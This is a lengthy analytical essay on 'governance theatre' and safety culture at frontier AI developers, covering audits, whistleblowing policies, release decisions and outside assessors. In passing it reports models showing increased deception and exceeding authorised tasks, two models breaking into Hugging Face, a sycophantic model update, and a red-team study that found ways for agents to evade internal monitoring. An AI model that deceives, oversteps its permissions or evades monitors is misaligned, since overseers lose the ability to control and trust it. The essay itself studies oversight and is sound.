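The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

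The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they had used. The department had not used its formal workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

Its choice of companies may be more revealing than its error rate. It took the 32 from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The check therefore covered only companies that had done at least part of what the law required, and missed employers that had published nothing.

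The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But it had received very few complaints, and the test calls suggest one reason for this. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller thought that it did.

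Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and it has more money, more staff and a new research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

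Local Law 144 has changed at least one employer's decision, so it is not pure theatre. That employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York because of the law. Some employers who received a bad audit and kept it private may also have replaced the tool. But the law makes such effects almost impossible to observe, and the researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether it had reduced or increased discrimination. If an employer would publish a good result, withhold a bad one and use the tool either way, the audit is theatre when a job seeker or an official takes it as proof of fairness.

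The law set no minimum standard for audited tools to meet. Its designers had hoped that job seekers would read the published audits and avoid biased employers, who would then demand fairer tools. But the audits had hardly any readers. Even the students, who had training and knew what they were looking for, often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the published reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

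### The case for symbolic policies

Several lines of research suggest that critics are too quick to dismiss policies that exist only on paper. Such a policy can take effect later if someone decides to enforce it. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years in an American primary school where teachers had long ignored official rules on accountability. When a new principal started enforcing the rules, teachers quickly changed how they worked, but the sudden loss of freedom caused a great deal of conflict.

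People outside an organisation can also use its promises against it. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to secure recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and accepted passages on human rights that its leaders had little intention of honouring. The following year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to document the government's breaches of these commitments, and similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. The text gave them a standard that the authorities could not easily disown, but the authorities still imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group, which disbanded in 1982.

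Some structures that begin as symbols have measurable effects. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 private American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity programmes were followed by more women and Black employees in management. Training did little, but making a committee or staff member responsible for progress was followed by broader gains. Employers who appointed someone may have been more committed from the start, so the comparison does not prove that the appointments caused the gains. Still, it suggests that a policy that gives a named person a job differs in practice from one that only expresses a value.

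Records also help after something has gone wrong. Kroll and colleagues value traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions behind it. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this reason. Software developers usually have a complete history of changes to their code but only patchy notes on the reasons for them, so an investigator can see what changed but not who accepted the risk. A false written statement is also easier to punish than a vague assurance in a meeting.

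Whistleblowers also need records. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified in 2021 that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls. The research still gave legislators and journalists evidence they could use. As Kroll and colleagues point out, the value of such evidence then depends on how well whistleblowing works. This places a heavy burden on individual employees.

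They also warn that large amounts of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none. Staff have to search it for the few pages that matter, and a company can use it to hide a risk while appearing to disclose it. They think documentation helps when a team uses it to argue about a design, rather than filling it in afterwards.

These are good reasons for a company to write policies and keep records, even ones that have no effect yet, but they don't give a regulator reason to be reassured. Governance theatre does harm mainly when a regulator accepts such documents as evidence that a risk is managed and stops looking for better evidence. A regulator can ask a company to keep its unused policy and still treat the risk as unmanaged.

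### A sincere audit and a cynical policy

Two hypothetical cases test the limits of the definition. In one, an AI developer hires an honest auditor to review its plan for responding to dangerous behaviour by its models. Over six weeks she finds eleven inconsistencies, and the company corrects them all. Her contract covers only the written plan, so she never learns that the monitoring system sends its alerts to an inbox nobody reads. Her review reassures the board but doesn't change how the company would respond to an emergency.

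Her audit is governance theatre, though everyone acted in good faith, because her contract did not allow her to send a test alert and she could not have discovered the unread inbox without one, however skilled she was. If she had been allowed to send one, the audit would not have been theatre, even if she had been only moderately good at her job. An audit that finds three in ten serious faults is a weak control, but its findings can still change a decision.

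In the other case, a company announces that any safety engineer may halt a release. Its executives want good publicity and expect nobody to use the power. For eighteen months nobody does, while customers and officials cite the rule as a sign that the company is responsible. Then an engineer invokes it over a test result she cannot explain. The executives would like to overrule her, but they have praised the rule too often in public, so they delay the release.

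From that day the rule is a control, whatever the intention behind it. Whether it was theatre before then depends on what would have happened if an engineer had tried to use it in the first month. If she would also have succeeded, it was never theatre, although it looked exactly like it. If the executives would have overruled her because they had not yet boasted about the rule, it was theatre until they committed themselves by publicising it. An outsider could not have told the difference by reading the rule, and would have had to ask the company to rehearse a halt with a real release waiting.

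## What is known about culture and practice at frontier AI developers

Public evidence about safety culture at frontier AI developers comes from the companies' policies, a few decisions about models, accounts from current and former staff, and a small number of outside assessors. Most of this evidence consists of documents, though the staff accounts add some perceptions of the culture. Few decisions are publicly known to have changed because of a safety concern, and no frontier developer appears to have rehearsed halting a release with outsiders watching.

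### Company policies and Measure 8.3

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared the published policies of eight developers with the EU's code of practice. One row of the comparison covered risk culture, the subject of the code's Measure 8.3.

Anthropic had the fullest entry. Its staff could report breaches of its safety policy anonymously to the executive in charge of that policy or to the board, and it had ruled out non-disparagement clauses that might discourage people from speaking up about safety. OpenAI let staff read summaries of advice from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results, and promised to track and investigate every reported breach. xAI said employees could take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to the government. The institute found no reporting channel or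 protection from retaliation in Google DeepMind's or Meta's safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no public framework, though Z.ai said 20 to 30 technical staff worked on safety.

These entries describe documents and, in two cases, safety teams. Measure 8.3 also lists staff surveys and appropriate action on reports as examples of a healthy culture, but the row contains no survey results, no count of reports and no example of a report changing a decision. The closest it has is OpenAI's promise to investigate, which doesn't tell outsiders how many reports arrived or what happened to them.

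The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, updates the row. Meta now promises confidential and anonymous channels but is still writing procedures for reports about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's staff can also report to an executive who does not answer to the head of its safety policy, which helps if the complaint is about the head. Google DeepMind's framework still has no reporting channel, but the company described its internal whistleblowing policy in a survey response, and the institute rated that policy slightly above OpenAI's. The empty entry in November therefore meant only that one document did not mention a policy.

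### How the index grades companies

The index covers the same eight companies and Mistral. The institute gathered evidence, most of it public, on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, up to 3 June 2026. It also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall score out of 4.3.

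The governance grade in the table covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The institute itself scored the whistleblowing policies out of 10.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
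| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

One passage in the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but its score would round down to a C if the institute treated it like the other scores.

The whistleblowing scores combine 29 items, drawn mainly from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. The leading companies did well on who could report and through which channels. Anthropic scored 10 for its AI-specific provisions, such as protecting people who report that the company deceived outside evaluators. But all nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems worked, for example by tracking how long investigations took or how often people who reported suffered retaliation. The institute also gave a zero wherever it found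 no information, so some companies may collect these figures and keep them private.

The institute's notes on good practice for reporting culture include an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The 70% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The institute's evidence includes no such survey from any of the nine companies, and the institute relied instead on public disputes, leaks and resignations.

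The institute accepts that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document, and that it has to assume companies' statements are true. One survey answer shows why that assumption matters. The institute asked each company whether it had released the same version of its latest model that it had tested. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had made further changes and described them all in the model's documentation. It added in a comment that the changes were very minor and that the summary published with the model had not mentioned them, but that its fuller reports, such as the one for an earlier model, gave more detail. Without the comment, readers would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

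Some of the grades also depend on policy views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still have a careful release process. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

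The survey adds information that companies would not otherwise publish, but they are free to ignore it. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that five companies answered the previous edition's survey. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to what companies disclose but a much weaker guide to how they behave, and a careful company that published nothing would fail.

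### Who can stop a release

The companies' frameworks differ on who makes the final decision. OpenAI's executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can reverse the executives. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the executive in charge of its safety policy. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing a greater risk, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Meta's chief AI officer both supervises the risk assessment and approves the release. The institute could not identify a body at Google DeepMind that can halt a release independently of the executives, and xAI's framework does not define who decides.

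These arrangements matter only when people disagree. Outsiders rarely learn of these disagreements, but in September 2026 they learned that OpenAI had changed a decision.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

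In this case a bad test result stopped a launch, so the test was not theatre. That is better evidence of a working control than anything in the company's framework. It is weaker evidence about culture, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its permissions, and the company was already under scrutiny after two of its models broke into Hugging Face. A harder test of its culture would be whether it held back a model that customers wanted but that endangered other people.

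The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI may have fixed the faults quickly. To judge the decision properly, outsiders would need to know who first objected, whether any executive argued for going ahead, and what result would have been good enough. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is hard to check from release dates alone, because companies rarely publish the dates they originally planned.

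### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Under the new version, it would take its competitors' actions into account when considering a pause.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and replaces some firm commitments with public goals. The company says it will promote the industry-wide measures through its own example, research and advocacy. It argues that pausing alone would remove little of the danger if rivals are going to build equally dangerous models anyway. Anthropic has since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stop together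 on terms that everyone can verify.

Critics regard this as a retreat. One of the index's reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description fits what a policy based on comparison could permit, not what Anthropic has done. In November The Next Web reported on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one reason.

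Anthropic's argument is reasonable as strategy, but the change weakens the policy as a control because it loosens the kind of advance commitment that Kroll and colleagues call for. Under the old terms, an engineer who wanted a pause had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. She may now also have to show that stopping would help even if rivals carried on, which is much harder to prove. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced a similarly difficult burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

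The change has some advantages. If Anthropic would not have kept its unconditional promise, it is more honest without one, though outsiders cannot know whether it would have. The new policy also provides for an outside review about once a year. But the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could make a dangerous decision and still pass if it followed the procedure.

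Other developers have made similar changes. According to the index's reviewers, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. Since four companies with different leaders and histories moved in the same direction, competition probably explains more of the retreat than any one company's culture does.

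### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He thought the company's problems went deeper than its rules.

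Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the main arguments of David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI. Robinson wrote that OpenAI looks for problems in its products and then improves its safeguards, and that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. At OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He had thought about staying to fight for changes, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider any. He concluded that much of the incentive for safety has to come from outside the company. He again called the culture broken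 in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra alongside Robinson's criticism, and this delay supports Pusateri's first claim. But a company can hold back a model that fails a test and still give its staff too little time to improve the tests. Pusateri's reply did not address Robinson's points about hiring and pace.

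Robinson could speak only for the people he had met, but readers could easily check his point about hiring if OpenAI published the number of its staff who have worked in aviation safety, nuclear power or similar fields. Manheim made much the same complaint about AI companies in 2023. Robinson's claim that staff were too busy to consider big changes is a perception, but his job brought him close to many launches.

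### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

Several people still working at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). People who expect punishment seldom side openly with a critic of their employer, so this is modest evidence that some of Anthropic's staff feel able to disagree. Coxon's forecast about extinction is, by itself, weaker evidence about the culture, because it could be right or wrong whether or not staff feel able to report problems.

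It may not be true of everyone there. Curi reports that the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and have great leverage over their employers. A junior engineer who runs safety tests is easier to replace and may feel much less free.

Some of this dissent seems to have changed decisions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support AI bills in Illinois and California. OpenAI says what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. These decisions were about politics, and employees who can influence lobbying may not be able to influence a launch.

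On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. 爱范儿 quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, who did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a serious step. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but its remaining staff still have to guess what they can share, and may keep quiet about more than the company intended.

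### What staff accounts can establish

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

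Four days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre of its systems.

Such reports cannot show how common a view is. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and an article based on five sources could read much the same whether 1% of them (about 50 people) or 40% (about 2,000) thought its culture had failed. The phrase "many employees" could also describe a wide range of numbers. People who resign are probably unhappier than those who stay, and people who agree to talk to a reporter usually have something they want to say.

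爱范儿 describes online sceptics who want anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. This would be useful, but it could strengthen a critic's credibility as well as weaken it. A former employee who still holds shares has a financial reason to stay quiet, so her criticism may deserve more weight. Someone who has already sold can criticise with little financial risk, but she may only now feel free to say what she thought all along.

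Accounts from departing staff are most useful when others can check them. A company could test Robinson's account of the pace by looking at how often its staff finished planned safety work before a launch. Anonymous accounts can also point to problems that surveys and policies would miss, such as doubts about unreleased models. An outsider with access to the company would then have to find out whether the doubts were justified and what the company did about them.

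### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

There is little comparable evidence on the other developers. Google employees have signed open letters alongside staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but few insiders at these companies have publicly described how they decide whether to release a model. Most of the disputes in the index concern other subjects.

An engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Meta obtained an emergency ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The case is about her book rather than AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers can infer from it what could happen to them if they criticised the company. At xAI, anonymous insiders leaked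 documents in 2025 about a project in which staff were asked to record their faces to train its model, Grok. xAI did not respond publicly.

The index found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. As with a low count of near misses, this may be because people are afraid to report, especially in China, where the institute says no legal framework protects people who report concerns about AI safety. The best-known Chinese case in the index is from 2021, when Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault.

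Low grades for Chinese companies may also partly reflect the kind of evidence the institute could find. Chinese developers answer mainly to binding rules and official standards, so they have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. Z.ai received an F for governance, yet it reported in the survey that it had run a full live emergency drill within the past year and tested its ability to withdraw a model. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Anthropic answered the same question with links to its policies. OpenAI cited its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI's answer is the strongest of the three because it describes an actual withdrawal, though the fault was one that users could easily notice.

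### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside assessors can check claims that the public has to take on trust. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

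That last finding is the most serious for anyone who relied on the report, because Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion even if the risk had been high. Limited capability also protects only temporarily, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

The review also shows why private access matters. Anthropic gave METR examples that it had left out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor using only public documents, as the Future of Life Institute mostly did, could not have discovered this. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing unflattering material to a reviewer who could publish criticism of it.

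### The terms for embedded assessors

Anthropic went further that month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

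METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. Examiners work for a regulator that can legally require a bank to admit them, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's consent. METR's staff may therefore hesitate to publish something that could lose them their access.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope may matter as much as the redactions, because even an honest assessor can't report on a dangerous system that its contract excludes.

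These terms seem to improve on what OpenAI described in the institute's survey earlier in the year. Evaluators could publish freely about a model after its release, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its safety reports. It acknowledged that many of its staff had begun using its latest model before outside tests of it were finished. In the same survey, Google DeepMind said that it published its own summaries of evaluators' findings and had the final say over the content.

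Financial ties can also compromise assessors, as they did the pollution auditors in Gujarat whom Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied. When the institute asked OpenAI about its evaluators' independence, the company listed METR and two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Apollo, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, was not on that list. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and says the payments never depend on their conclusions.

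METR's work at OpenAI suggests that testers with access can find what a survey misses. In the survey, OpenAI said that its monitoring system covered all standard uses of coding agents inside the company. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports several ways for an agent to avoid that monitoring. The researchers also learned that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's survey answer could still have been accurate, because training runs are not a standard use of coding agents, but few readers would have noticed that it left them out.

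OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers' findings may have prompted the change, or OpenAI may have planned it after the Hugging Face break-in. Either way, outsiders know both the old practice and the new one.

Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the missing passages would have changed its conclusions. After an earlier assessment of OpenAI, METR said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the company's review. That assurance is useful, but its value depends on METR's independence. Delays are harder to make up for than redactions, because a report that arrives three months late may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

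## How to write a policy whose working can be checked

METR's testers could find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring because a monitor either detects what an agent did or misses it. Most safety policies are harder to test because nobody has written down what would count as failure. A company can solve part of this problem by stating, for each commitment, who is responsible for it, what triggers it, what evidence it should leave, and what observation would show that it isn't working.

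### A policy for a company of 300

Suppose a developer called Tarn employs 300 people and releases ten models or major updates a year. Tarn is invented, and its policy is an illustration with six clauses:

1. Stopping a release. Anyone who works for Tarn, including contractors, may stop a release by entering a reason in the deployment system. The software will not publish the model until the head of safety, who does not report to the product team, lifts the stop in writing.
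2. Answering objections. Someone with the power to change the decision answers every safety objection in writing within five working days, and always before the release it concerns. The answer says what Tarn will change, or why it will change nothing and what evidence would alter that view.
3. Release criteria. Before testing begins, the head of safety records the results that would block the release. The criteria are a minimum, and changes to them apply only to models that Tarn has not begun to test. Only the chief executive may override them, by signing her reasons. An independent director reviews each override within 30 days.
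4. Reporting concerns. Anyone may report a concern to an outside service, anonymously if they wish, or go straight to the authorities. Tarn acknowledges each report within two working days and gives monthly updates. Nobody may punish a person for a report that the person reasonably believed. Anyone unhappy with the outcome may appeal to the independent director.
5. Measuring culture. Each year an outside researcher surveys and interviews staff, and plants known errors in test reports. The board records what it will change as a result.
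6. Retiring paperwork. Each year the owner of every safety form, report and meeting names a decision that it informed. If the owner cannot, Tarn suspends it in some teams for six months, then retires it everywhere or restores it.

| Clause | Owner | Trigger | Evidence it leaves | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops | Head of safety | Someone enters a stop | Software log of each lock and its removal | A rehearsed stop fails to hold a real release |
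| 2. Answers | Executive in charge of the release | Someone objects | Dated objections and answers | Answers arrive after the launch, or all read alike |
| 3. Criteria | Chief executive | Tarn plans a new model's tests | Dated criteria, test results and signed overrides | A model misses a criterion and goes out without an override |
| 4. Reports | Independent director | Someone makes a report | Case log, and later checks on the person who reported | A test report gets no reply, or people who report lose pay or leave |
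| 5. Culture | Independent director | The annual date, or a change of leadership | Results, response rates and board decisions | A bad result leads to no decision |
| 6. Paperwork | Chief operating officer | The annual review | List of artefacts, each with a decision it informed | The list only grows |

All this might take Tarn about 870 hours of staff time, or half of one employee's working year. That assumes two hours on each of 60 objections, 20 hours on the criteria for each of ten releases and half an hour of everyone's time on the survey, which add up to 470 hours, plus another 400 hours for everything else. Delayed launches and outsiders' fees would probably cost more than the staff time, and a small company may object that it cannot afford all this.

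Small companies may be able to improve safety without hiring. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, in which researchers encouraged managers and workers to cooperate on safety. The firms gave more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents, without taking on more workers. These were ordinary workplace accidents, though, and cooperation is cheaper than testing an AI model. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, and may exempt them from some reporting. A developer of ten people could merge several of Tarn's roles, but it should still find someone outside the company to review overrides.

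### Stops and strategic objections

Most people with a concern need only an answer, so Tarn should make objecting as easy as commenting on a colleague's code. Stopping work is for cases where an answer might come too late. Clause 2 requires Tarn to say what evidence would change its decision. Nobody told the Challenger engineers what evidence would change the decision to launch.

Some people will use stops strategically. An engineer might block a rival team's launch to win resources for her own project, or block every release because she thinks nobody should build advanced AI. If all 300 staff entered one unfounded stop a year, and the head of safety spent a day on each, releases would be delayed by an average of 30 days.

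Tarn can limit the damage without judging anyone's motives. The head of safety can lift a stop within the hour if the reason is plainly wrong, and can require new evidence before reviewing the same complaint again. She should look at the test result before she considers who gains from the delay, because a self-interested objection can still be correct.

Tarn also needs a rule about bad faith. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) protects people who reasonably believe that something needs attention, but not people who raise a concern they know to be false or misleading. This is a good model because it protects people whose reasonable beliefs turn out to be mistaken.

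### Criteria, overrides and the courts

Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators set limits on risk and that developers prove that their risks fall below those limits. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. Tarn could not calculate such a probability with any confidence, so its criteria refer to test results, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions. Tarn can still accept the burden of proof by treating the criteria as unmet if a test is missing or nobody can explain its result.

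A company that sets its own criteria can also change them. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them since February 2026. Some changes were small, and frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons that show exactly what changed in several of the revisions, and Tarn should do the same.

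The same list shows why Tarn's new criteria cannot apply to a model already in testing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, and its reason for the delay may have been sound. But if a company relaxes each rule it breaks, it will soon appear to comply with all of its rules.

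In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may pause development even when its policy does not require a pause. Tarn's criteria are "a minimum" so that it, too, can hold back a model that meets them. Without those words, a product manager could argue that a model that passes every listed test must be released, even if an engineer has found a danger that nobody thought to list.

Tarn's lawyers will worry that if a model later hurts someone, a claimant could use the signed override to show that the chief executive knew about a failed test and released the model anyway. Signatories of the EU code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but because the code is voluntary, it cannot prevent a court from treating the report as evidence.

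The worry is legitimate, but it also gives the chief executive a reason to hesitate before signing. A careful written answer can help the company's defence too, by showing that somebody competent considered the danger. Tarn should train staff to record facts, reasons and doubts, and to leave legal liability to the lawyers.

If a policy requires overrides to be signed, executives may respond by making them in conversation instead. An inspector can detect this by comparing the release criteria with the test results. Any model that was released despite missing a criterion should have a signed override.

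### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise people who report concerns

Tarn can borrow some of its wording on reporting from real companies, although few have published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was the first frontier developer to do so, in 2024. In survey answers from November 2025, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said their policies were not public, and Z.ai preferred not to answer.

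Anthropic published a policy the following month. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, called it partial because it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). Anthropic released a revision to staff in February 2026 and made it public in March. The revision added more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Tarn should copy the informal route, because an unsure engineer may be willing to ask a question before she is willing to report.

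OpenAI's policy has the better definition of a safety concern. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The policy applies to contractors and interns as well as employees, and it counts subtle punishments, such as deliberately isolating someone, as retaliation. A billing engineer who notices a dangerous test result by chance would therefore have a clear right to speak up, which she may lack under California's SB 53.

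The policy is weaker on deadlines. When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of AI safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for other AI safety concerns, and says its review of them is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they conclude that this is the case, the review can end without a verdict on the concern itself.

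OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, because experts can honestly disagree about safety in ways no investigator could settle. But a safety concern may be more urgent than expenses fraud, especially just before a release, so Tarn ties its deadline to the release.

One passage in OpenAI's policy could discourage objections. It asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, and the policy also encourages people to raise safety concerns. But an engineer can rarely tell from a meeting whether the reasoning was sound, and well-meaning people can debate at length and still miss a fault. Tarn should leave this passage out and ask only whether someone has answered the objection.

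*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) judged the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though it said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no route of appeal, no measures of whether the system works and no clear account of how independent the compliance team is. The policy also does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide these anyway, but its staff cannot tell from the policy.

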